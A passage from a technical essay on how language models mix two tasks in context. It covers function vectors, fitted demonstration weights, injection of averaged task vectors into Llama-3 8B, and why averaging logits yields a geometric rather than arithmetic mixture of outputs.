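Even if every head meets these conditions, the sum of several heads' outputs can lie off the segment, because each head has its own attention weights. Suppose one head writes (4, 0) for task A, another writes (0, 4) for task A, and both write (0, 0) for task B. The single-task vectors are then v_A = (4, 4) and v_B = (0, 0). On a mixed prompt, the first head puts a total attention weight of 0.3 on task A and the second puts 0.6, so their outputs sum to (1.2, 2.4). This state is about 0.85 from the nearest point on the segment, (1.8, 1.8), where λ = 0.45. Nonlinear feed-forward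 networks can move the state further from the segment before it reaches layer 14 or 19. The argument from attention therefore implies a state near the segment, with some displacement that a two-axis plot might well miss.

### Isolating the contribution of one demonstration

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured how individual demonstrations combine in pretrained models. They tested six open Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on prompts of 3, 5 or 10 demonstrations. Their main results come from the smallest Gemma, which has 2 billion parameters. They computed a function vector for each prompt by summing the outputs of the selected heads (20 in the smallest Gemma) at the last position, whereas Todd and colleagues had averaged a function vector over many prompts.

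To isolate demonstration i, they masked attention so that the last position could attend only to that demonstration and to the final input. The function vector from this masked run, v_i, is the contribution of demonstration i. They then fitted the function vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

v_full ≈ w_1 · v_1 + w_2 · v_2 + … + w_n · v_n

The weights come from a least-squares fit, which minimises the total squared error. All the prompts in a batch share one set of weights, so w_2 is the weight for the second slot in the prompt, whichever demonstration fills it. This is a stricter test than fitting each prompt separately.

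The fit was good but approximate. The mean cosine similarity between the fitted and actual vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was at least 0.925. A cosine of 0.925 corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees. The mean R², the share of variance the fit accounts for, was at least 0.875.

Wang and colleagues argue that the result is not trivial, even though an attention head outputs a weighted sum by construction, because the weights depend on the whole prompt. Many nonlinear layers produce the query vector, so removing demonstrations could change it and shift the attention weights across the entire prompt. There is therefore no guarantee that contributions measured one at a time will add up, or that the same weights will work for many prompts.

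They also ran two baselines. When they scrambled the coordinates of the v_i, the fit fell to nearly zero. When they took the v_i from other prompts for the same task, the cosine was often still 0.80 to 0.85 and R² often 0.70 to 0.80. Most of the fit therefore comes from what all vectors of a task have in common, which limits what we can learn about the weights from a single-task prompt. If all the v_i were equal to one vector v, the weighted sum would be (w_1 + … + w_n) · v, and any weights with the same total would fit equally well. A mixed-task prompt would be more informative because its v_i would point in different directions depending on the task.

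A reconstructed vector can closely resemble the original and still fail to work in the model, so Wang and colleagues added the reconstruction to bare queries and compared its accuracy with that of the actual function vector. The reconstruction recovered most of the accuracy. In a smaller check with 20 demonstrations, on two tasks and two Gemma models, it reached 0.82 to 1.12 times the original's accuracy, with cosines of 0.85 to 0.97. The R² in that check fell as low as 0.69, which is a reason for some caution about the 60-demonstration prompts that Xiong and colleagues used.

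A vector can also pass the injection test with the wrong length, because the researchers tried a range of layers and scaling factors (1 to 25 in the small Gemma) for each vector and kept the best accuracy. The test therefore shows that the reconstruction has roughly the right direction, but an averaged task vector must also have the right length to match a mixed prompt's output.

### How much weight each demonstration has

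Attention also moves information between demonstrations, so the third one may already contain information from the first two. Wang and colleagues call this contextualisation. They compared the intact model with a version where they blocked attention between the parts of the prompt, which kept each demonstration isolated until the last position attended to it.

When demonstrations of an ordinary task were isolated, later ones generally received moderately more attention. In the small Gemma, with ten isolated country-to-capital demonstrations, the centre of attention was at position 5.98, compared with 5.5 for equal attention. If attention rises in a straight line along the prompt, the last five demonstrations received about 57% of it. In the intact model the centre moved earlier, to 5.44, or about 49% on the same assumption. With ten demonstrations, the centre also moved earlier for most of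 the other ordinary tasks. The slope in the French and German example above is therefore steeper than the slope in these heads, and when demonstrations are equally clear, each task's share of attention may be fairly close to its share of the demonstrations.

Ambiguous demonstrations changed this. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which about two thirds of the demonstrations fit more than one rule. In a past-tense task, "let → let" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", while "make → made" fits only the first. In English-to-French translation, "menu → menu" is ambiguous and "soldier → soldat" is clear. Other prompts used Chinese characters with the same simplified and traditional forms, Japanese translations that are also correct Chinese, and words such as "Jupiter" that are already capitalized.

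Even with isolated demonstrations, the heads generally attended more to clear demonstrations than to ambiguous ones. To find the source of this preference, the researchers kept the query vector fixed and swapped the keys. Ambiguous demonstrations given the keys of clear ones attracted as much attention as the clear ones, apart from the effect of position. Giving clear demonstrations the keys of ambiguous ones also removed the preference. The keys therefore encode something about how informative a demonstration is.

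Contextualisation strengthened the preference for clear demonstrations. In the past-tense task with ten demonstrations, three of them clear, the clear ones received 32% of the attention when isolated, close to their 30% share by count, and 61% in the intact model. In the intact model, each clear demonstration therefore received about 20% on average, and each ambiguous one under 6%.

The fitted weights moved the same way. These are from the small Gemma with five demonstrations, and in the two ambiguous tasks the clear demonstrations are numbers 2 and 4:

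| Task and condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital, isolated | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Country to capital, intact | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Ambiguous past tense, isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguous past tense, intact | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| Ambiguous capitalisation, isolated | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
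| Ambiguous capitalisation, intact | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.48 | −0.09 |

In the ambiguous past-tense task, the two clear demonstrations have 46% of the total weight when isolated and 77% in the intact model. In the capitalisation task, they have 53% and 92%. If every demonstration had equal weight, these two would have 40%.

The fitted weights differ from the attention weights. On the country-to-capital task, the intact model spread its attention almost evenly over the five demonstrations, yet the second has nearly twice the fitted weight of most others. This may be a side effect of the fit, because if the v_i are almost parallel, least squares can't determine their individual weights well, and small differences between the vectors can shift a lot of weight from one to another.

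If the same preference operates in a mixed-task prompt, each task's share of the attention could differ from its share of the demonstrations, even when the order is random. In a prompt that mixes "name the capital" with "repeat the country", "Singapore → Singapore" is correct for both tasks, so it might get little attention, and the task with more such demonstrations would lose weight. The number pairs have a similar problem, since "40@40=40" fits both copying tasks.

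### Separating routing from content

Contextualisation could improve a function vector by directing attention to better demonstrations, which depends on queries and keys. It could also change what those demonstrations contribute, which depends on values. If it only redirects attention, a mixed prompt reweights the same task vectors. If it changes the values, a French demonstration may contribute a different vector among German demonstrations than among French ones, and averaging the single-task vectors would combine the wrong vectors.

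Wang and colleagues used four runs to separate the effect of queries and keys from the effect of values. They recorded queries, keys and values from the intact model and from the model with isolated demonstrations, then combined them in four ways: all three from the isolated run, only queries and keys from the intact run, only values from the intact run, or all three from the intact run. For each combination, they extracted the function vector and measured its best injection accuracy, F.

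The effect of either part can depend on whether the other is already in place, so they averaged over the two orders. With 0 for isolated and 1 for intact, and with queries and keys named first, the effect of routing is

φ_QK = ½ [F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½ [F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

and the effect of values, φ_V, has the same form with the roles exchanged. Suppose the four accuracies are F(0,0) = 0.40, F(1,0) = 0.60, F(0,1) = 0.45 and F(1,1) = 0.70. Routing then accounts for ½ (0.20 + 0.25) = 0.225 and values for ½ (0.05 + 0.10) = 0.075, which together make up the whole gain of 0.30.

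In the study's 180 combinations of model, task, prompt length and arrangement with ambiguous demonstrations, routing raised accuracy by at least 5 percentage points in 146 and values did so in 56, but only 3 of those gains came from values alone. On ordinary tasks, contextualisation often made little difference, and neither routing nor values reached 5 points in 48 of 90 combinations. Routing therefore improves accuracy more reliably than values, mainly when some demonstrations are ambiguous.

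Values do change, though. When the researchers kept the intact routing and switched only the values, the cosine similarity between the two versions' average function vectors ranged from about 0.75 to 0.98. On ordinary tasks, the similarity dropped as the number of demonstrations grew from 3 to 10. A cosine of 0.75 is an angle of about 41 degrees, which is large enough to matter when testing whether two output distributions match. These demonstrations all came from one task, and demonstrations of a second task might change the values more or less.

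The final input can also affect the routing. Wang and colleagues took the query vector from prompts with either unrelated demonstrations or a different final input. With ambiguous tasks, a different final input mostly reduced the total attention on demonstrations, while unrelated demonstrations changed which ones the heads attended to most. The exception was capitalisation, where the final input had more influence on which demonstrations received the most attention. Results varied across ordinary tasks, with country to capital depending more on the final input and past tense more on the demonstrations.

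An averaged vector is the same for every query. If the routing in a mixed prompt depends on the query, "Japan" and "Peru" could produce different mixing weights after identical demonstrations, and a single λ could be right on average but wrong for both queries.

### From ambiguous prompts to mixed ones

Wang and colleagues mention task superposition only in their discussion, where they say their account could plausibly explain it. Their evidence suggests that the function-vector heads combine contributions roughly additively, without an obvious winner-take-all step. They explicitly allow that tasks may compete elsewhere in the model, including in the layers that turn the combined vector into an answer.

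Their prompts were also ambiguous rather than mixed. One rule fits every demonstration in the past-tense prompts, and the model has to find it. A mixed-task prompt contains two sets of clear demonstrations that no single rule fits, so a preference for clear demonstrations doesn't determine how attention should divide between the two sets.

The fit also did not require a true weighted average, in which the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Least squares allows any weights, and a few of the fitted ones are slightly negative. Each row of the table above sums to between 1.09 and 1.16, although the study describes the weights as normalised. The result is therefore a linear combination that is close to a weighted average. It applies to the summed output of a few heads, whereas Xiong and colleagues plotted whole hidden states.

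Wang and colleagues also analyse a simplified transformer with one attention head, which learns two tasks whose answers are always +1 or −1. Every training prompt comes from one task, though some of its demonstrations are ambiguous because they fit both. They prove that if the best solution beats chance, every clear demonstration of task A supplies the same vector u_A, every clear demonstration of task B supplies −u_A, and ambiguous demonstrations get no attention when a clear one is present. The output then changes linearly between the two vectors.

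The theorem doesn't cover mixed-task prompts, but its structure implies that, given clear demonstrations of both tasks, the head would output M_A · u_A − M_B · u_A. The model's answer would then be M_A times task A's answer plus M_B times task B's answer. With masses M_A = 0.3 and M_B = 0.7 and answers of +1 and −1, that is −0.4. Averaging vectors averages the outputs in this model because its last step is linear by the theorem, whereas a language model's last steps are nonlinear.

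The same structure does not determine how the head divides its attention among the demonstrations. In a training prompt for task A, all the clear demonstrations supply the same vector, so the output is the same however attention is divided among them. Training therefore does not correct a bias towards recent demonstrations or towards one kind of demonstration, but that bias changes the output on a mixed-task prompt. If pretrained models learned most tasks from text that showed one task at a time, this could be one reason why different models favour different tasks when the demonstrations are evenly split.

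## Injecting averaged vectors into a language model

If a mixed prompt leaves the hidden state roughly between the single-task vectors, then inserting a state between them into a run without demonstrations should produce a mixed output. Xiong and colleagues tried this on Llama-3 8B with two pairs of tasks from the sets in their projection. In one pair, the model copies the first or the second of two numbers. In the other, it writes out a two-digit number in German or Italian.

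For each pair, the procedure was:

1. For each task, average the hidden state at the last "=" over 100 prompts of 60 demonstrations, which gives one candidate vector per layer.
2. Patch each candidate into its own layer on 100 bare queries and keep the layer with the highest accuracy. This was layer 14 of 32 for copying and layer 19 for translation.
3. Choose a mixing weight λ and compute the weighted average v(λ) of the two task vectors.
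4. Overwrite the hidden state at the "=" of a bare query with v(λ) and let the remaining layers finish. Record the probability of task A's answer, of task B's answer, and of all other outputs together.
5. Average these three probabilities over 100 queries, then repeat for the next λ.
6. For comparison, run mixed-task prompts in which task A has a share λ of the demonstrations, and average the same three probabilities.

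The researchers chose the injection layer based on accuracy on single tasks. They did not tune the injection to match the mixed prompt, so another layer might have given a closer match.

### Both answers, with more other mass

The averaged vectors made the model split its probability between the two tasks' answers. But the model put more probability on other outputs than it did with the mixed prompts, and the probability of each answer varied less linearly with λ. The probability on other outputs was large for the translation pair, although the German and Italian answers were still the two most likely outputs in most cases. The October 2024 version of the paper shows these results as curves and gives no numbers for them in the text. It reports no distance between the injected and prompted distributions, and uses the KL divergence only for the mixed prompts in the scaling test.

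Xiong and colleagues conclude that averaged vectors are sufficient to produce task superposition but do not fully explain it, and they leave other explanations to future work. They are less careful in their list of contributions, where they write that the averages "can reproduce the superposition effect". The experiment supports the claim that averaged vectors make the model mix tasks, but it is evidence against the claim that they reproduce the model's output on mixed-task prompts.

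The two correct answers can rank first and second even when most of the probability is on other outputs, so their ranks are weak evidence of a match. For example, the German answer could have a probability of 0.20 and the Italian 0.15, with the remaining 0.65 split among at least five other outputs, each below 0.15. It would help to know what the other outputs are, because French number words, digits copied from the query and misspelt German would each point to a different fault in the averaged vector.

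Part of the other mass may not come from averaging the vectors. At λ = 0 and λ = 1 the injected vector is an ordinary task vector, so the ends of the curves show how well each vector works alone. For example, if the other mass were 0.20 with the German vector alone, 0.30 with the Italian one alone, and 0.45 at the midpoint, the mean of the two ends would be 0.25. Averaging the vectors would then account for only the remaining 0.20 at the midpoint.

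The two deviations also overlap. Write o(λ) for the other mass, and suppose that the two answers divide the rest exactly in proportion to λ. Task A's probability is then

P_A(λ) = λ · (1 − o(λ))

If the other mass is zero at both ends, 0.30 at λ = 0.25 and 0.75, and 0.40 in the middle, then P_A is 0.175, 0.30 and 0.525 at the three inner points, where a straight line would give 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The curve bends even though the model splits the remaining probability between the tasks in the exact ratio λ to 1 − λ. Plotting the share P_A / (P_A + P_B) next to the other mass separates changes in this split from probability lost to other outputs.

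The translation pair adds a complication because its answers are longer. Llama-3 represents a two-digit number as one token, but "siebenundachtzig" (87) takes several. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a patch at the "=" has to keep all of them high. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and the first has a probability of 0.45 in both the prompted and the injected run. If each later token has a probability of 0.99 in the prompted run and 0.85 in the injected run, the whole answer has a probability of 0.43 in the prompted run and 0.23 in the injected run. With two such answers, the other mass is about 0.14 in the prompted run and 0.53 in the injected run, even though the first-token probabilities for the two languages are the same in both runs.

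Some evidence suggests that a patch at one position has less effect as the output gets longer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) tested answers made up of several subtasks separated by commas. A task vector from the colon before the answer was not enough to support the later subtasks. Patching the commas with hidden states from the matching commas in eight-demonstration prompts worked better, though accuracy stayed below that of single tasks. The loss should be smaller for a number word, which is one answer to one task. Comparing only the first tokens of the German and Italian answers would show how much of the other mass comes from later tokens.

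### A hard switch can look like a smooth mixture

The average over 100 queries also can't show whether the output on each query changes gradually or suddenly as λ increases. Suppose the model gives all its probability to task A when λ is above a query's threshold, and all to task B when λ is below it. The average probability of A at a given λ is then the fraction of queries whose thresholds are below λ. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that fraction equals λ, and the plot shows the same straight line as a model that mixes perfectly on every query. If they cluster around 0.5, the plot shows an S-curve, which gradual changes on each query could also produce.

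A distance between average distributions has the same blind spot. Suppose the mixed prompt gives 0.5 to each answer on every query, while the injection gives 0.98 and 0.02 on half of the queries and the reverse on the other half. The averages agree exactly, so their KL divergence is zero. On each individual query, the divergence of the prompted distribution from the injected one is

0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.98) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.02) ≈ 1.27

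A model's output can switch suddenly when researchers interpolate between hidden states. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) interpolated between two prompts' hidden states at the last position after the first layer, using 50 evenly spaced values. They measured how far the model's final hidden state moved from its starting point. For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in" instead of "very", the final hidden state barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. The difference between the logits of the top two predictions changed in a similar way. For prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to linear.

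The jumps grew sharper with model size and with training in tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in Llama models but not in Gemma. They also note that the jump may come at different points for different pairs, which would smooth the aggregate curve as described above.

It is unclear how far this carries over to task vectors. Patching after layer 7 of 28 gave a smoother curve than patching after layer 1, but the curve still jumped significantly around the middle. Xiong and colleagues patch deeper, at 44% and 59% of the model's depth, which leaves fewer layers to sharpen a difference. Their vectors are also means over 100 prompts, and the two tasks in each pair are closely related, so the vectors may behave more like "mist" and "dust" than like "very" and "in".

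A closer parallel comes from steering, in which researchers add a multiple of some vector to the hidden state. The averaged vector can be rewritten as

v(λ) = v_B + λ · (v_A − v_B)

so with two tasks, averaging means starting from task B's vector and adding a fraction of the difference between the two means. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used difference vectors of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took the difference between the mean activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, scaled it, added it to the model's activations, and recorded the probability of the "Yes" or "No" that matched a target persona. This probability followed an S-curve as the scale grew, because the log-odds changed about linearly.

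If the copying tasks respond in the same way, then

ln(P_A / P_B) = a · (λ − λ_0)

where a is the steepness and λ_0 is the weight at which the two answers are equally likely. For illustration, take a = 8 and λ_0 = 0.5:

| Mixing weight λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A's share, calibrated mixed prompt | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Task A's share, S-curve | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

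This would fit the less linear response that Xiong and colleagues report, and the arithmetic of logits gives a reason to expect it. A steeper curve is closer to a hard switch. But a choice between "Yes" and "No" leaves little room for other answers, so the steering results don't help explain the extra probability on other answers.

Anyone with the per-query data could quickly check whether the model mixes the two tasks on every query or switches between them from query to query. The check is to average the smaller of P_A and P_B over all queries at λ = 0.5. The result would be near half the average of P_A + P_B if the model mixes, and near zero if it switches.

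### The injected run has no demonstrations

Even with a perfect vector, the two runs would differ, because only the mixed prompt has demonstrations that the layers above the patch can attend to. For the copying tasks, there are 18 such layers. The demonstrations show the form of an answer (a lower-case number word, for example) as well as the task, so their absence might account for some of the extra probability mass on other outputs.

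The evidence is mixed on whether the later layers still use the demonstrations. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, kept five demonstrations of one task in the prompt and overwrote hidden states with means from another task's prompts, mainly in the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Overwriting the last token of the final demonstration never changed the task at any layer, and neither did overwriting the first token of the query. Overwriting the output tokens of all five demonstrations at layer 8 did change it for some task pairs. When the prompt showed words being repeated and the new states came from an uppercase task, the model gave the uppercase answer in 94% of 50 tests. However, the mean over all 56 pairs was only 16.7%, and most pairs had ten test inputs, so the preprint doesn't give enough support for its general claims.

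The failure at a single demonstration token is not surprising, since the other demonstrations still showed the original task. It also doesn't contradict the conflicting-task test by Hendel and colleagues, who overwrote the final separator, a position that Cheng and Zhang did not test. The more useful finding is that overwriting the demonstrations had much less effect by layer 12 and almost none by layer 16, or 57% of the way up. By then the query's own positions seem to hold most of the task information. If Llama-3 8B behaves similarly, a patch at layer 19 of 32 comes after the demonstrations have had most of their effect, while a patch at layer 14 may come a little early.

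However, both studies measure accuracy from finished answers. A late contribution from the demonstrations could move a tenth of the probability from "other" to the correct answers without changing which answer is most likely. That shift would not show up in their accuracy results, but it is large enough to keep the distributions from matching.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* gives another reason to expect a difference. It conjectures that an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration, formed as a linear combination of the original ones. If so, an averaged vector would give the later layers one demonstration that is half "copy the first number" and half "copy the second", while the mixed prompt has 60 separate demonstrations, each clearly showing one of the two tasks.

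### The missing three-way comparison

Xiong and colleagues compare the mixed prompt directly with the averaged vector. These two conditions differ in several ways at once, and a third condition between them would help to separate the causes. For a given query and share λ, the three are:

- **(a)** the mixed-task prompt, with a share λ of its demonstrations from task A
- **(b)** a bare query, injected with the mean hidden state of many mixed-task prompts with the same share
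- **(c)** a bare query, injected with λ · v_A + (1 − λ) · v_B

The gap between (a) and (b) measures what is lost by compressing a mixed prompt into one vector. The gap between (b) and (c) measures the failure of linearity, which is how much the mixed prompt's vector differs from the average of the single-task vectors in ways that affect the output. The same layers process the injected vector in (b) and (c), so equal vectors would produce equal outputs.

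The KL divergence is awkward for this purpose because the gaps don't combine in a simple way. Total variation is easier to work with:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P_i − Q_i|

Total variation distance (TV) is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and TV(a, c) is never greater than TV(a, b) + TV(b, c). The table shows two invented outcomes that differ only in the middle condition, with the results for the mixed prompt and the averaged vector held fixed.

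| Condition | Task A | Task B | Other | TV from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome: (a) mixed prompt | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 | |
| (b) vector from mixed prompts | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| (c) averaged vector | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Second outcome: (a) mixed prompt | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 | |
| (b) vector from mixed prompts | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| (c) averaged vector | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

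The total variation distance between (a) and (c) is 0.32 in both outcomes, so the existing experiment can't distinguish them. In the first, about half of that distance would remain even with the best combination of the single-task vectors. In the second, one vector can reproduce the mixture almost perfectly, but the average is not that vector.

Comparing only three categories gives a lower bound on the distance between two runs, because both can give "other" the same total probability but spread it over entirely different tokens. A proper test would compare the full next-token distributions for each query. It would also measure how much the outputs of two mixed prompts differ when the prompts have the same share and query but different demonstrations, since an injection shouldn't be expected to come closer to a prompt than another such prompt does.

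Each gap has more than one possible cause, and an extra run can help explain each one. Between (a) and (b), the later layers lose access to the demonstrations, and the vector loses information specific to one prompt and query. To isolate the effect of the first change, an experimenter can keep the mixed prompt but block attention from the last position to the demonstrations in every layer above the injection layer. If the output hardly changes, losing access to the demonstrations did not cause the gap.

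A gap between (b) and (c) could arise because the mixed prompt's vector lies off the segment joining v_A and v_B, or because it lies on the segment at a different weight. The S-curve above illustrates the second case. With a = 8, an average at λ = 0.25 gives task A a share of only 0.12. A calibrated prompt with a quarter of its demonstrations from task A gives it a share of 0.25, which corresponds to a weight of 0.36 on the curve. The mixed prompt's vector could therefore be an exact weighted average of v_A and v_B, and the injection would still fail to match because it used the wrong weight. A fourth condition would inject the weighted average closest to the mixed prompt's vector, at weight λ̂. If that closed the gap, the weighted-average account would still hold, but the weights would differ from the shares of the demonstrations.

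The tasks should also be more varied. Both pairs use a single input format, and in the copying pair both answers are numbers already in the query, so the later layers only have to pick one. Mixing "name the capital" with "give the first letter" would require the model to retrieve a fact for one task and inspect the spelling for the other. One model and two pairs of similar tasks are a narrow basis for a general claim that averaging works or that it doesn't.

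A brief search found no published results for the three-way comparison. In a related experiment, *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors for the same task from demonstrations and from written instructions. The two kinds of vector differed, and using them together helped, but both represented the same task, so the experiment did not test a mixture of tasks.

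Condition (b) would have needed little extra work in the original study. Xiong and colleagues had already extracted vectors from mixed prompts in Llama-3 8B for their projection, for both sets of tasks and at the same two layers. They would only have had to inject those vectors into bare queries and record the probabilities.

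## Why averaging vectors is not averaging outputs

When Xiong and colleagues injected averaged vectors into Llama-3 8B, its probabilities for the two answers curved more as λ changed than they did with mixed prompts, and it gave more probability to other outputs. Both deviations would follow if everything between the injection and the softmax were linear. No real language model is linear there, so this derivation only shows what averaging would do if the later layers neither reduced nor added to the deviations.

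### Averaging logits multiplies probabilities

Write z_A for the logits after an injection of task A's vector, and z_B for the logits after an injection of task B's vector. If the later layers are linear, injecting v(λ) produces the weighted average of the two:

z(λ) = λ · z_A + (1 − λ) · z_B

The softmax exponentiates the logits, which turns this sum into a product. With p_A and p_B for the two single-task distributions, the probability of token i is

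p(i) = p_A(i)^λ · p_B(i)^(1−λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all tokens. This is a geometric mixture. A model that gives each task its share of the probability outputs an arithmetic mixture instead:

p(i) = λ · p_A(i) + (1 − λ) · p_B(i)

Xiong and colleagues describe task superposition with a formula. For each task, they multiply the probability of an output given the task by the probability of the task given the prompt, then add the results. They call this an over-simplification of how a language model works.

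The two mixtures can give very different probabilities to a token that is likely under one task and unlikely under the other. Suppose λ = 0.5 and an answer has a probability of 0.9 under task A and 0.0001 under task B. The arithmetic mixture gives it a probability of about 0.45. In the geometric mixture, its numerator is √(0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0095, slightly less than that of a token with a probability of 0.01 under both tasks. A correct answer to one task can therefore be no more probable than a token that is unlikely under both.

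### An example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens: the answer to task A, the answer to task B, and a third token that is wrong for both. Task A's vector gives them the logits (6, 0, 3), and task B's vector gives them (0, 6, 3). Each vector works well alone, giving its own task's answer a probability of 0.950, the other task's answer 0.002, and the third token 0.047.

| Mixing weight λ | Averaged logits | Geometric mixture (A, B, third) | Arithmetic mixture (A, B, third) |
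|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | (3, 3, 3) | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.476, 0.476, 0.047 |
| 0.60 | (3.6, 2.4, 3) | 0.541, 0.163, 0.297 | 0.571, 0.382, 0.047 |
| 0.75 | (4.5, 1.5, 3) | 0.786, 0.039, 0.175 | 0.713, 0.239, 0.047 |
| 1.00 | (6, 0, 3) | 0.950, 0.002, 0.047 | 0.950, 0.002, 0.047 |

At the midpoint, the third token is seven times as probable as it is under either vector alone. Its numerator is still 0.047, but the normaliser Z is 0.142, so its probability is 0.047 / 0.142 ≈ 0.33. Z is below one whenever the two distributions differ, so averaging them always raises the probability of a token that is equally probable under both tasks.

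The response to λ is also curved. At λ = 0.6, the odds of A to B are about 3.3 to 1 in the geometric mixture and 1.5 to 1 in the arithmetic one. The geometric mixture's log-odds are 12 · (λ − 0.5), which gives the S-curve that steering experiments suggest, with a steepness of 12. That steepness is the sum of the gaps between the two answers' logits under task A's vector and under task B's vector, which are 6 each.

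Unequal logit gaps also move the crossing point, the weight λ on task A's vector at which the two answers are equally likely. If task A's vector gives its answer a logit 8 higher than the other answer's, and task B's vector gives its own a logit only 4 higher, the crossing point is λ = 4 / 12 ≈ 0.33. An even average then makes task A's answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as task B's, even though both vectors would have close to 100% accuracy when tested.

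Averaging stronger task vectors can put more probability on tokens that answer neither task. With logits of (10, 0, 7) and (0, 10, 7), each vector alone puts a probability of about 0.95 on its own answer and 0.047 on the third token. Averaging the logits gives (5, 5, 7), which puts 0.79 on the third token. The result depends on how strongly each vector suppresses the other task's answer, which single-task accuracy does not measure.

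The example is an unfavourable case for averaging because both vectors put their leftover probability on the same token. If task A's vector favours one wrong token and task B's another, with logits of (6, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 6, 0, 3), the two wrong tokens have a combined probability of 0.18 at the midpoint. The derivation therefore predicts that the extra probability in the German and Italian pair should go to tokens that are moderately likely under both vectors, perhaps digits or English number words.

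Losing the demonstrations could also raise the probability of other outputs, but an experimenter can test for the effect of averaging without fitting any parameters. The full logits at λ = 0 and λ = 1 determine the geometric mixture at every other λ, so the experimenter only needs to compute that mixture for each query and compare it with the output of the injected run. If the injected output is closer to the arithmetic mixture, the later layers are doing something more useful than a linear map would.

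### The calibrated output needs a state off the segment

The logits (5.31, 5.31, 3) would produce the arithmetic mixture at λ = 0.5, but they are not a weighted average of (6, 0, 3) and (0, 6, 3). In any weighted average of those two vectors, the logits of A and B average exactly 3, which is also the third token's logit, so they can't both exceed it. Adding a constant to all three logits doesn't help, since it doesn't change the softmax output.

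If the later layers were linear and ignored the demonstrations, a hidden state that gave the calibrated output would thus have to lie off the segment between v_A and v_B, in a direction that raises both answers. A two-axis plot can hide such a displacement. The location claim and the matching claim would then conflict in this example, because a mixed prompt whose state was an exact weighted average could not give the calibrated output.

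### Later layers and the length of the vector

In Llama-3 8B, 18 layers follow the injection for the copying tasks and 13 follow it for translation. The feed-forward networks and attention heads in these layers are nonlinear. They might turn a small difference in the injected vector into a jump in the output, as Janiak and colleagues saw between dissimilar prompts. Or they might compute each task's answer separately and combine the results, which could bring the output closer to an arithmetic mixture.

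Normalisation is another source of nonlinearity. Llama models rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each attention and feed-forward step, and again before computing the logits. This matters because averaging vectors shortens them unless they point the same way. For two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity c, the midpoint is √((1 + c) / 2) times as long as either vector, which is 0.71 when they are at right angles and 0.97 when c is 0.9. Two hidden states from the same kind of position have a lot in common, so averaging may shorten plain task vectors only slightly and function vectors more.

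Suppose the two states in the three-token example are at right angles and only the final normalisation and the output layer remain. Normalisation rescales the midpoint to the length of the original states, which raises its logits from (3, 3, 3) to (4.24, 4.24, 4.24), but each token still gets a third of the probability. At λ = 0.6, the odds of A to B rise from 3.3 to about 5.3. Normalisation therefore makes the curve steeper but leaves the third token's probability at the midpoint unchanged.

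When more layers follow the injection, v(λ) also makes up a smaller part of the final state than either single-task vector would, because it is shorter, and the later layers' default output makes up a larger part. Each layer computes its output from a normalised copy of the hidden state, so the output doesn't shrink with the vector. The layer then adds this output to the original, shorter state. Rescaling v(λ) to the length of the single-task vectors before injecting it would be an easy way to measure how much this matters.

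### Adding up evidence in log-odds

How far a real model departs from the linear case is an empirical question, and the steering experiments of Bigelow and colleagues offer a partial answer. They treat demonstrations and steering vectors as two ways of changing the same quantity, the log-odds of a concept c against its opposite:

log-odds = a · m + b + γ · N^(1−α)

Here m is the multiple of the steering vector added, and N is the number of demonstrations. The constant b is the model's leaning before any intervention, a sets the strength of the vector, and γ sets the strength of the demonstrations. The exponent α makes later demonstrations count for less than earlier ones. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior and demonstrations supply evidence.

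With invented values of a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, a model with no steering needs 16 demonstrations to reach even odds, since −4 + √16 = 0. Adding one unit of the steering vector reduces this to four demonstrations, since −4 + 2 + √4 = 0.

The main tests used five personas, such as psychopathy and moral nihilism, with 1,000 yes-or-no questions for each. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the rest, so a general bias towards "Yes" would not be mistaken for the persona. The researchers varied N from 0 to 128 and added the vector at the layer where it had the most effect (layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B). For every combination of N and m, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts. They then fitted the four constants to 725 of these averages per persona and model, holding out a few neighbouring values of m at a time.

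The predictions for the held-out values correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B, and at 0.97 or 0.98 in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. The correlation was 0.96 on a task with three answers, where the prompt permuted the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. These correlations slightly overstate how well the formula fits, because long prompts produce many probabilities close to 1. Even so, the formula fits a large grid of conditions with only four constants.

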